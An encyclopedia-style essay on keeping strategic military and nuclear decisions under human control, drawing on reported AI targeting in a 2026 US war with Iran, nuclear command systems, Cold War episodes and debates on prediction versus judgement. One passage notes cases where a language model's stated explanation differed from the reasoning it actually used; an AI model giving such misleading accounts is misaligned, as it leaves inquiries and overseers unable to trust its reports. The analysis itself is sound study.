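# Human control of strategic military decisions

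## Strategic decisions and the machines that now inform them

Human control of strategic military decisions is the principle that people, not automated systems, should decide whether a state goes to war, attacks a nuclear power's forces or uses nuclear weapons. Governments faced this problem during the Cold War, when computers first sorted radar and satellite signals for signs of a missile attack and officers had to judge whether an alarm was real. The problem has returned in a wider form because armed forces now use artificial intelligence to analyse intelligence, propose targets and draft plans. Some of these systems are large language models, which are trained on text to generate and analyse language. The United States first used such models on a large scale in combat in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to The Decoder's article *US military uses Anthropic's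 Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

### Levels of decision

A strategic decision is a military choice that can change whether states are at war, how far a war goes, or how other states align. Military staffs distinguish it from two lower levels of decision. A tactical decision concerns one engagement, such as whether a ship's captain fires on an approaching aircraft. An operational decision concerns a campaign, such as which parts of an air-defence network to attack and in which week.

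A decision's effects are not always in proportion to its level. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because target planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, class the bombing as a tactical mistake, at the opposite end of the scale from Napoleon's invasion of Russia. It was tactical in that it concerned a single building, but crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and Beijing suspended military contacts with Washington.

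The Iran war is the reverse case. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that they had met their military objectives in under forty days. Yet in late November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that Iran was still striking American forces in the region and that few oil tankers were risking passage through the Strait of Hormuz. Most of the thousands of tactical choices had presumably succeeded on their own terms, but they had not settled the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

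The definition therefore depends on what a choice can change, whatever the rank of the person who makes it. A rule that reserves strategic decisions for political leaders works only if somebody recognises that a decision is strategic. No staff would mistake the killing of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the war for a routine strike. A strike on an embassy mislabelled as a supply office is harder to recognise as strategic. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress after the Belgrade bombing that an intelligence officer had doubted beforehand that the building was the supply office. The officer raised this with colleagues, but the attack went ahead.

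### From signal to act

A strategic military decision involves six steps, from the first signal to the act. In a missile warning, for example, satellites and radars detect heat and movement (sensing). Analysts work out whether the signals come from a missile or a faulty sensor, and whether a missile means an attack or a test (interpretation). Staff officers set out what the leader could do (options), and someone advises one course over the others (recommendation). A person with the authority approves or rejects it (authorisation), and crews carry out the order (execution). In practice the steps overlap and staffs return to earlier ones, but separating them is useful because an official who promises that a human will decide is usually referring only to authorisation.

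A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments, forecasts or recommended actions to a person who formally decides. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, works through an example. Analysts ask a system to find targets in their area. It combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When news arrives that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The system returns one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes.

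The officers in this story are choosing among sites that the software ranked, with weapons it matched and a civilian toll it calculated, although the software has authorised nothing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that such systems structure the decision before a human becomes involved. They add that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover these systems. The software may also have a role after an officer signs off on the decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define these systems by six functions, one of which is automating steps in carrying out a decision, such as writing and sending the message that assigns a target to a unit.

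### Reported uses in the Iran war

American officials have confirmed AI's general role in the campaign but given few details. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, said in an interview that AI did the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification, but he would not name the tools (Manson, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, 2026). Cooper said much the same in a video and added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026).

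The fullest official account comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform built by Palantir, and a companion data platform had enabled the strikes on more than 13,000 targets. He said that the two had cut targeting timelines from days to seconds, and elsewhere in the statement that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures presumably measure different things, but he gave no method for either, and he was making the case for extending the technology to more than three million users. He also said that Maven offers one shared picture to everyone from the operator in the field to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the President, which is more relevant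 to strategic decisions than either figure.

Most details of what the system did come from unnamed sources. People familiar with the programme told the Washington Post that Maven ran with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and that the two together proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance (relayed by A News in *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran*, 2026). Manson's sources also said Claude was inside Maven. According to a Guardian report relayed by The Decoder, the platform recommended weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. If these reports are right, AI worked on options and recommendations as well as on the sifting that Hawkins described. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported a senior Pentagon official's claim that Grok, the model of Elon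 Musk's company xAI, was also used in the strikes (*ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi*, 2026).

The evidence is weakest on the part AI played in the war's worst known error. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by late November, so nobody outside the Pentagon could say how much each was to blame.

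All of this concerns how to fight the war, but AI may also have influenced the decision to start it. Sources relayed by A News said that Maven produced its hundreds of targets while the military was still preparing for a possible attack. A president who asked what a war would involve, and how quickly it could go, would then receive an answer based partly on such a list. No official has confirmed this inference, but it is a fairly modest one given Stanley's account of a picture shared all the way up to the President.

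### Reported uses in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, lists five functions that the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review assigned to the American system:

- detecting an attack, giving warning of it and characterising it
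- adapting nuclear plans
- bringing the President and advisers together to confer
- receiving and executing the President's orders
- managing and directing the forces

These cover nearly every step from sensing to execution. Two rules govern them. The forces must always be able to use the weapons exactly as ordered, and must never be able to use them without the President's explicit authorisation. Neither rule covers a president's valid order based on false information, which is what worries people most about AI in warning and analysis.

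Official US statements about AI in nuclear command describe intentions more than working systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decision-making while keeping it subordinate to human authority. In earlier remarks collected in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), he said that when a president asked how to carry out a given course of action, he wanted to return with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command suggested that AI could pick the fastest and most secure route for sending an order from the national leadership to the crews. A Space Force colonel spoke of using it to predict when equipment would need maintenance.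 All of them left the decision itself to a person, and Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said that this person would be the President.

Analysts differ a little on how far matters have moved since. Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear AI is a lower priority at the Pentagon than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although efforts to use AI in the cybersecurity of NC3 continue. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute saw signs in February that both the United States and China were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems, as The Straits Times reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The two readings are compatible, because low-priority work can still advance and Saalman described only signs of integration in programmes that governments keep secret.

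The public evidence is clearest for early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's technology-buying office, went further in September 2026 with *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, which invites companies to offer software that fuses radar, satellite imagery and classified reports into a running picture of missile and space threats, displaying data within five seconds of its arrival. The office wants alerts with confidence scores that can feed an analyst's work, a human-supervised process or a fully automated one. The invitation describes only what the office would like to have. It covers missile threats in general,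 and Agahi draws the link to nuclear warning.

### The loop, and three kinds of escalation

The Defense Innovation Unit's choice of workflows reflects terms used throughout the debate. With a human in the loop, a person must authorise the action before it can happen. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person can intervene to stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without human involvement. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the American usage to a 2012 Pentagon definition that concerned weapons and the selection of specific targets. Nuclear-armed states have since made broadly similar pledges of human control over nuclear use.

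The terms fit a missile battery better than a head of government. Every decision-support system has a human in the loop by definition, because a person still has to approve the action. The label applies whether that person had a day to think or ten seconds. Control is nominal when a person gives formal approval but lacks the time, information or freedom to decide otherwise. Even a sincere promise of human control can leave the person a small role. Neuman insisted on a human in the loop, then described that human's task as making sure the transmitted data were right.

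Escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. Deliberate escalation is intended, as when a government widens its bombing to force a concession. Inadvertent escalation follows from an intended act that one side did not expect the other to see as escalatory. For instance, an air force might destroy a radar to protect its bombers without knowing that the radar also served the enemy's nuclear warning network. Retaliating against an attack that never happened is also inadvertent escalation, because the leader means to respond to an attack but the other side sees him attack first. Accidental escalation begins with an act that nobody with authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised launch. A human in the loop is an obvious guard against accidental escalation but a much less obvious one against inadvertent escalation, because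 a person has already approved the act that causes it.

### The case for human control

The case for keeping strategic decisions with people comes down to four premises:

1. The consequences of these decisions are political, and they reach far beyond the battlefield.
2. The situations are too complex and too rare for prediction alone to settle what to do.
3. Automated or machine-advised action raises the risk of unintended escalation.
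4. A human decision reduces these dangers.

From these it follows that a person should make the decision, and should do so in more than name.

Few people dispute the first premise as a description. On the second, Agahi usefully distinguishes detecting a launch, which software may do well, from judging whether the launch is a real threat, which requires an understanding of the political and military setting that software may lack. That judgment is harder because no two states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so neither machines nor generals have a record of such crises to learn from.

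The third premise has support from inside the nuclear forces. Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor at Strategic Command, warned in August that adversaries' use of AI may leave less time for decisions and increase the risk of escalation, as Eurasia Review reported in *USSTRATCOM Commander* (2026). Rosen and Anderson-Samways fear something similar from a state's own systems, which may favour escalatory options because they optimise for tactical gain and give too little weight to politics. But the premise is a claim about the net effect, and AI may also reduce some risks. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, and Agahi points out that AI could help operators recognise a faulty sensor.

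Premise 4 is the most contested, and the conclusion depends on it. The other three premises describe a danger, and they would still be true if people handled it worse than machines do. People have handled it badly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed the errors of an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides. Such checks are useful in a campaign of 13,000 strikes, where one day's review can correct the next day's targets, but they help much less with a decision that a state may take only once.

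Other critics accept that human judgement has value but doubt that it has much effect once software is involved, since a person who sees only what a system has selected may do little more than approve the result. The most radical objection to human control comes from nuclear deterrence. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to ensure retaliation even if an American first strike killed its leaders. If there were signs of a nuclear attack and the link to the leadership was lost, the system would pass launch authority to a lower-level official. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand. They think that relying on leaders who may be dead or unreachable to order retaliation is a weakness that could invite an attack.

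## Why wide political consequences are said to require a human decision

A decision for war has political effects far beyond the battlefield, but those effects alone do not show that a person must make it. Software already runs much of an electricity grid, where a mistake can affect millions of people. Those who want a human decision have offered three further reasons, which concern the values that a strategic choice trades against each other, the authority to take a state to war, and the need for somebody to answer for the decision. These arguments rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

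Most research on military AI deals with weapons and targeting in a war already under way. A smaller literature deals with the earlier decision whether to fight, known as the resort to force. In an early article, Deeks, Lubell and Murray argued that machine learning could make such decisions more accurate but could also do harm. In *Computer says, "war"?*, which introduces a collection of 13 newer articles, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect AI to enter the decision by two routes. A decision-support system may inform the leaders who decide, or an automated defence, such as a system that answers cyber attacks, may start a war by itself. They concede that this is partly speculation. Their article appeared in January 2026, a month before the Iran war. The target lists that Maven reportedly produced before that war are an early, unconfirmed instance of the first route.

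### Lives, allies and territory have no common measure

A government deciding whether to fight weighs lives, alliances, territory and reputation against one another. Software that chooses among options needs some measure to maximise, and nobody has agreed how many lives an alliance is worth. On this argument, a person must choose because the software has no such measure.

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) reaches a similar point by studying integrators, the people who fit AI systems into a government's existing procedures. It compares advice on war with cryptography. Users of a cipher know they want secrecy, and they can learn that the cipher has failed. In 1943 American codebreakers read Admiral Yamamoto's travel plans, and American pilots shot down his aircraft. Users of a system that advises on war often cannot say beforehand what they want from it, beyond the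 right advice, and they cannot find out afterwards whether they got it. If a government strikes first because software classified an enemy's troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody can then observe whether the attack would have come.

Investigators can check some of the factual claims behind a war, as they did in Iraq after 2003, when they found no stockpiles of banned weapons. But they cannot compare the war with the peace that would have happened instead. Nobody therefore knows which past decisions to go to war were right, so engineers cannot train software on past wars and their results to measure whether a new decision is right.

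The obvious objection is that leaders could state their priorities in advance and let software apply them. Governments already do something like this in alliance treaties and rules of engagement. A blockade is a good test of this idea because protecting an ally can raise the risk of nuclear war. Suppose a nuclear-armed state blockades another state's island ally, and the following invented numbers are correct. If the protecting state does nothing, the ally has a 40 per cent chance of surviving as an independent state, and the risk of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent. If it escorts supply ships through the blockade, the ally's chance rises to 70 per cent and the risk of nuclear war to 1.1 per cent.

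A simple ranking of priorities gives bad answers here. A leader who put the avoidance of nuclear war above everything else would have to abandon the ally, since any help adds some risk, and an adversary who learned of the ranking could take one ally after another. A leader who put the ally above everything else would have to accept any nuclear risk at all. The software needs a rate of exchange. Let L stand for how bad it would be to lose the ally, and N for how bad a nuclear war would be. Escorting the ships is the better choice if

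0.30 × L > 0.01 × N

which means that N must be less than 30 times L. The leader would have to have decided, in peacetime, whether a nuclear war is more or less than thirty times as bad as the loss of this ally.

One minister might put the ratio at 10 and another in the same cabinet at 1,000, and no experiment could show which was right. The ratio might also reasonably change during the crisis. The islanders might decide that they would rather accept terms than starve, or other allies might make clear that they would take a retreat to mean the end of their own guarantees. A leader could write such conditions into the instructions, but only those she had thought of. Governments seem to recognise this limit. The North Atlantic Treaty, probably the best-known statement of priorities in advance, commits each member, when another is attacked, to such action "as it deems necessary".

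A defender of the objection can fairly reply that the leader who sends the escorts has acted as though the ratio were below 30, whether or not she wrote a number down. People lack an agreed measure just as machines do, and software might help by showing a leader what ratio each option implies. The value argument therefore shows only that somebody has to choose the trade-off, preferably with the actual case in view, and that no amount of data will make the choice unnecessary. Müller and colleagues similarly distinguish pursuing goals, on which military doctrine gives leaders usable guidance, from setting them, which is much of a decision for war. Neither the argument nor this distinction explains why a human would choose better than a machine.

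Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, draws on the just war tradition, the body of thought on when war is permissible, to try to supply that explanation. By Erskine and Miller's summary, he argues that leaders need moral and political wisdom and a "tragic sensibility", presumably an alertness to the harm that even a justified choice does, and that relying on decision-support systems stops them from developing these qualities. Karina Vold, in the same collection, is more hopeful and thinks such systems could narrow the options to a manageable number and make up for fatigue and emotion. Both may be right, since a system could help a tired leader make a better decision now but weaken that leader's judgement over ten years of use. Renic's claim also depends on leaders having the wisdom in the first place, and many wars suggest that some leaders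 lacked it.

### Who may take a state to war

The argument from authority avoids this difficulty because it does not require leaders to be wise. Its premise is that a decision for war binds a whole population, and that people have reason to accept it only if it comes from an office whose holder they can question, remove or prosecute. Software holds no such office, so letting it decide takes the power away from the office to which the constitution gave it, even if the decision is a good one.

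Constitutions assign the power to go to war differently. The US Constitution lets Congress declare war and makes the President commander-in-chief. According to Müller and colleagues, civilian leaders in most states decide after a process that involves officers, intelligence analysts, lawyers and democratic oversight bodies. All of these participants can object, and they all leave records.

An official inquiry under Sir John Chilcot spent seven years examining Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq and concluded in 2016 that the government had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful options. Sarah Logan, another contributor to the collection, observes that such inquiries depend on the minutes and memoranda that officials produce as they deliberate, and she worries about what happens when AI replaces some of that process. Müller and colleagues recommend logging all of a language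 model's inputs and outputs. That would help, but they also point to cases in which a model's explanation of its reasoning differed from the reasoning it had used. An inquiry could then have a complete log and still not know why the system recommended war.

An office can also lose authority without anybody formally giving it up. Erskine and Miller warn that a decision may seem partly outside a state's control if it depends on companies and their systems. This is a practical concern because Maven and the language model reportedly running inside it both belong to private firms. Erskine and Miller also doubt that a president would receive a single machine-made assessment. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each may build its own tools. If two systems give conflicting answers about whether an attack is coming, somebody has to decide which to believe,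 and a third system could not settle who is entitled to make that decision.

The objection to this argument is that many leaders face little accountability, and some rule without elections. Even in Britain accountability came late, since Tony Blair had been out of office for nine years when Chilcot reported. Erskine and Miller remark that, in the era of Putin and Trump, it matters which humans are in the loop. The usual reply, that a machine would add no accountability, is correct, and it is enough to answer anyone who proposes automation as a remedy for bad rulers. Autocrats also answer to somebody more often than the objection implies. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, with his conduct over Cuba among their grievances, and they could not have held a computer to account in any comparable way.

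A harder version of the objection would compare a dictator with a machine whose rules an elected parliament had debated and passed. The rules would have more democratic authority than the dictator's orders. But parliament would have voted only on the general rules, not on the war they produced. A dictator is also unlikely to install such a machine. If he automated anything, he would presumably choose the rules himself, and he would be as unaccountable as before and able to blame the computer. The authority argument is therefore strongest where the checks on leaders work. Elsewhere it gives a reason not to make matters worse, but it does not justify the leader's authority.

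### Somebody has to answer for the decision

The argument from responsibility starts from the possibility that leaders could blame a computer. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US Defense Department institute that teaches security officials, describes machine outputs as "moral insulation". Calculations, confidence scores and procedural checks come between the leader and the killing, and the leader may come to experience the violence as something the system approved. As a remedy, the chapter insists that commanders cannot give their responsibility away, but it rejects a general ban on military AI. Erskine and Miller see the same temptation in people's habit of treating language models as though they could reason and reflect. A leader who believes that the machine deliberated may also believe that it can be blamed.

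A machine cannot bear responsibility for a decision, so the blame may fall on nobody. Sienknecht, in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, attributes this gap partly to AI systems not being moral agents. The other cause is that no single person seems to have made the decision, because so many people build, install and consult these systems. *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024) starts from the moral premise that it is unacceptable for lethal violence to occur with no responsible subject to blame. Sienknecht proposes "proxy responsibility", under which a designated person answers for what the system decided, and an AI oversight body within the government that would make such an assignment possible. This would let investigators identify who is responsible, but it might also add another layer of the kind DKI APCSS distrusts, since a leader could blame the oversight body as easily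 as the software.

Such a decision can bring blame at home, but it also affects other states, whose governments need someone to deal with. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Clinton apologised in public and by telephone, and an American envoy went to Beijing to explain how it had happened. The United States later paid compensation to the victims and for the building. China did not accept the explanation, but the two governments resumed their dealings. Müller and colleagues want governments that use AI in such decisions to have diplomatic channels ready for calming the other side and a policy on restitution already in place.

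The same episode is the best evidence against the argument. People far below Clinton, whom he had probably never met, mistook the embassy for a supply office, and he answered for their error. A president could answer for a machine's error in the same way. International law similarly holds states responsible for what their armed forces do, although legal scholars have not settled when an honest mistake would excuse a state whose automated system started a fight. If a person can answer for a decision without having made it, the need for someone to answer for it is no reason to keep the decision with people.

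This objection works for apology and compensation, which come afterwards. It works less well for explanation. Beijing doubted an account based on human error and outdated maps, and it would have had more reason to doubt one based on a system whose workings the Americans themselves could not reconstruct. The objection fails for bargaining during a crisis. A leader who offers to hold fire for a day in return for a withdrawal must be able to do so, and the other side must believe it. If an automated system may strike in the meantime, the offer is worth little. The responsibility argument therefore supports human control over what happens next more strongly than it supports the idea that a person must have made every earlier decision.

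### One torpedo in October 1962

The blockade of the island was invented, but the United States imposed a real one on Cuba in October 1962, after it discovered Soviet missiles there. American ships and aircraft hunted the Soviet submarines in the area. On 27 October they repeatedly dropped signalling depth charges, small explosives meant to tell a submarine to surface, around B-59, which carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. The Americans do not seem to have known that such submarines carried nuclear weapons. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) records that the US Navy forced another submarine to the surface on 31 October without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

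National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* repeats the usual account, though it notes that the details are controversial. In that account, the captain could fire only if all three senior officers aboard agreed. Captain Valentin Savitsky gave the order and one officer agreed, but Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, refused. When the story became public in 2002, the historian Thomas Blanton told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

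The evidence is weaker than the story suggests. Its main source is Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on board and whose recollections appear in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002). Orlov remembered Savitsky shouting that they would blast the Americans and die doing it. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. In this version, the captain changes his own mind and nobody vetoes him.

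It is even disputed whether Savitsky gave the order. The National Security Archive, the Washington research group that translated Orlov's account, calls his description of the order controversial, and the encyclopedia article *Soviet submarine B-59* says other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given it. But according to Peace News, two other members of the crew, the navigator Viktor Mikhailov and the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko, recalled that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo and then changed his mind. The historian Serhii Plokhy used their memories in his book *Nuclear Folly*.

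Arkhipov played down his own part when he spoke at a Moscow conference in 1997, in a talk published in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. The National Security Archive reads the talk as implicitly confirming that the captain could have used the torpedo. But the danger Arkhipov described came after the submarine had surfaced, when an American aircraft's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. In a passage that the Archive quotes, he said the commander might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at it or around it.

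All of these accounts date from decades after the event. According to the encyclopedia article *Vasily Arkhipov*, the historian Sergey Radchenko argued in 2024 that the case for Arkhipov's role relied on oral testimony. The sources also disagree about whose consent was required. The National Interest's *A Hidden Russian Submarine Almost Killed Millions during the Cuban Missile Crisis* says that the consent of the captain and the political officer would normally have sufficed, and that Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be aboard. At most, the evidence supports the claim that Savitsky probably ordered the torpedo readied and then changed his mind after talking to two colleagues. Arkhipov may have persuaded him, but nobody can now establish this.

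Even the modest version poses a problem for both sides of the debate about machines. A device set to fire when it detected explosions close to the hull would have fired the torpedo. But the danger also came from a person, and a lock that opened only with a code from Moscow would have prevented the launch whatever Savitsky shouted. The purpose of that lock, also a machine, would have been to keep the decision with the political leaders. That same weekend, Kennedy and Khrushchev were exchanging the letters that ended the crisis. If the torpedo had sunk an American ship, Khrushchev would have had to answer for a nuclear attack he had not ordered and persuade Kennedy that there would be no second one.

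### Rank, weapon or foreseeable consequence

B-59 also complicates the rule that political leaders must make strategic decisions. Firing at a destroyer is an ordinary tactical decision for a submarine captain. On B-59, that decision could have started a nuclear war, so a government needs a way to identify such decisions in advance. It could use the rank of the person deciding, the weapon, or the foreseeable consequences. Any of these criteria could define "major military actions" in the 2026 understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi.

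Rank is the weakest guide because it cannot be used to identify the decision. On B-59, the choice had in practice fallen to whoever was on board. If The National Interest is right about the usual procedure, an extra senior officer was there by luck. Once a government has identified the decision, it can use rank to determine who has to make it.

A rule based on the weapon is much easier to apply than one based on consequences. Everyone on B-59 who handled the torpedo knew that it was nuclear, so they could tell that the rule covered it without forecasting Kennedy's reaction. Engineers can also build the rule into a lock. But it would not cover killing a head of state with an ordinary bomb, destroying a radar that serves an enemy's nuclear warning network, or bombing an embassy. Nor would it have covered the weak, non-nuclear signalling charges that American crews dropped above B-59.

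Foreseeable consequences best match the definition of a strategic decision, but they are the hardest criterion to apply. The American crews did not know about the nuclear torpedo, so they could not foresee that their charges might provoke its use. If every destroyer captain had to ask Washington about every remote possibility, the navy could not operate, and leaders would soon approve the requests without reading them.

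It is probably sensible to let the type of weapon set the minimum level of approval and to add a list of targets whose political effects are predictable: another state's leaders, its embassies, its nuclear forces and their warning and command systems. Any strike on a listed target would need approval from the political leadership, whatever the weapon and however junior the officer who proposed it. The list would not have prevented the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade, because the planners did not know that their target was an embassy. A rule allowing the intelligence officer who had doubts to halt the strike until someone senior had looked into them might have prevented it.

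## What complexity demands of the person deciding

AI is appealing for strategic decisions partly because software can sift far more signals than any staff could read, and so might reveal facts that people miss, such as the nuclear torpedo aboard B-59. Those who want humans to make these decisions answer that war is poorly suited to forecasting, and that even a perfect forecast would leave a leader with a choice to make. Better software could refute only the first of these claims.

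### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make the best-known version of this argument. They say that AI makes people more important in war because it takes over only part of deciding. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, and regard today's AI as a better and cheaper way to do the prediction.

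They use "prediction" as *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) had already used it, to mean filling in any missing information from the available data. A program therefore predicts when it recognises an image or translates a sentence, as well as when it forecasts the future. Judgement means deciding which outcomes are good or bad, and by how much. Lindsay's later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), gives the example of software that forecasts the chance of rain. Whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much its owner minds getting wet and how much of a nuisance he finds the umbrella.

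A missile warning calls for both prediction and judgement. Someone has to predict whether the marks on a screen are missiles, and judge whether it would be worse to lose forces by waiting or to start a nuclear war by mistake. In everyday speech, an officer who correctly guesses that an alarm is false shows good judgement, but in Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms he has made a good prediction. This difference affects what we can conclude from the famous false alarms of the Cold War.

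Goldfarb and Lindsay expect demand for judgement to rise as forecasts become easier to produce, just as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter, because somebody has to decide what each new forecast is worth. But greater demand for judgement does not guarantee a greater supply. A staff that receives ten times as many forecasts may think less about each of them.

People can sometimes make the necessary judgements in advance. Some medical diagnoses lead to one obvious treatment, so a developer could write it into the software, whereas the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient. The 2020 paper sorts military tasks by whether people can judge in advance and by the quality of the data. Logistics has plentiful data and clear goals, so armed forces can automate much of it. Intelligence and planning have plentiful data but require difficult judgements, so software can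 help if people direct and check it. Automating tasks with clear goals but poor data is dangerous, because a weapon may fire on something it has misidentified. Strategy and command combine poor data with difficult judgements, and the paper argues that people have the advantage over software there, which could be true even if people were bad at strategy.

### Why war is hard to forecast

Machine learning needs examples, and wars between states are rare. Crises do have base rates, though, so a book reviewer on the defence website War on the Rocks goes too far in arguing that each war is so particular that the number of comparable cases can never exceed one. A base rate is how often an event happens before anyone considers a particular piece of evidence. IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts* reports that, of international crises since 1945, roughly a quarter involved no violence, about a third minor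 clashes, another quarter serious clashes, and 17 per cent full-scale war. An analyst who knew nothing else about a new crisis could reasonably start with a 17 per cent chance of full-scale war. But the figures cover only disputes that had already become serious, so somebody has to decide whether the present dispute belongs among them.

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that software would have to learn from simulations how adversaries behave when nuclear war is close. A simulated adversary behaves as its designers think a real one would. A system trained on thousands of simulated crises may have learned only one team's theory of the enemy, and its confidence would depend more on the number of simulations than on the quality of that theory.

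Adversaries also make forecasting difficult, because an enemy who learns of a forecast can act to defeat it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a military problem, a clever adversary will change the problem, perhaps by inventing tactics that are new to the software, pursuing an aim nobody anticipated, or planting false data for the software to learn from. Lindsay adds that governments bluff about their strength. He follows a common theory of war, which treats the outbreak of fighting as evidence that at least one side misjudged the other. If both had known how the war would go, they would have preferred a deal that spared them the losses of fighting. If the theory is right, governments have the strongest reasons to hide the facts that a forecaster most needs.

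Deception works on people as well as software. In October 1973 Egypt disguised its preparations for war as an exercise, and Israel's intelligence chiefs, who had watched similar exercises before, thought an attack unlikely until the last hours. An enemy's ability to adapt is a reason to distrust all forecasts of war, whether people or software make them. People have an advantage only if they notice sooner than software does that a situation has stopped resembling the past, and there is little evidence that they do.

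Contested goals create a more specific problem for software, because machine learning works best when each attempt produces a clear score. Lindsay observes that war aims are ambiguous and change as the fighting goes on, and that military organisations then fall back on measuring their own performance. The count of 13,000 targets in Iran looks like an example.

Lindsay checks war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that suit machine learning. He finds complications with all eight, although he thinks war comes closest to meeting the condition that the task tolerate error. Some of the conditions are now dated. For example, one is that the task should not require long chains of reasoning from background knowledge and common sense, but language models have made that much less of an obstacle. Other conditions depend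 more on the task than on the software. They require plenty of past examples, clear feedback and a problem that does not change quickly.

The lack of past nuclear crises also makes a system hard to test. Lindsay recalls that the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that its software would have to work the first time, against weapons whose characteristics the enemy could alter on the day of battle. Ordinary military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Parnas was writing about an older kind of AI, but his point about testing applies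 to newer kinds too.

A system that advises on war may also add complexity. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, imagine one in which some models look for departures from peacetime patterns in sensor data and others search reports for anything unusual. Both feed a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to a third group of models that propose strategies. An early error could then reach the leader twice, first in the analysis and again in a recommended strategy that seems to confirm it. Assaad and Williams warn that more components create more ways for one fault to set off others, and that a realistic test of the system may be impossible until a leader has acted on its output.

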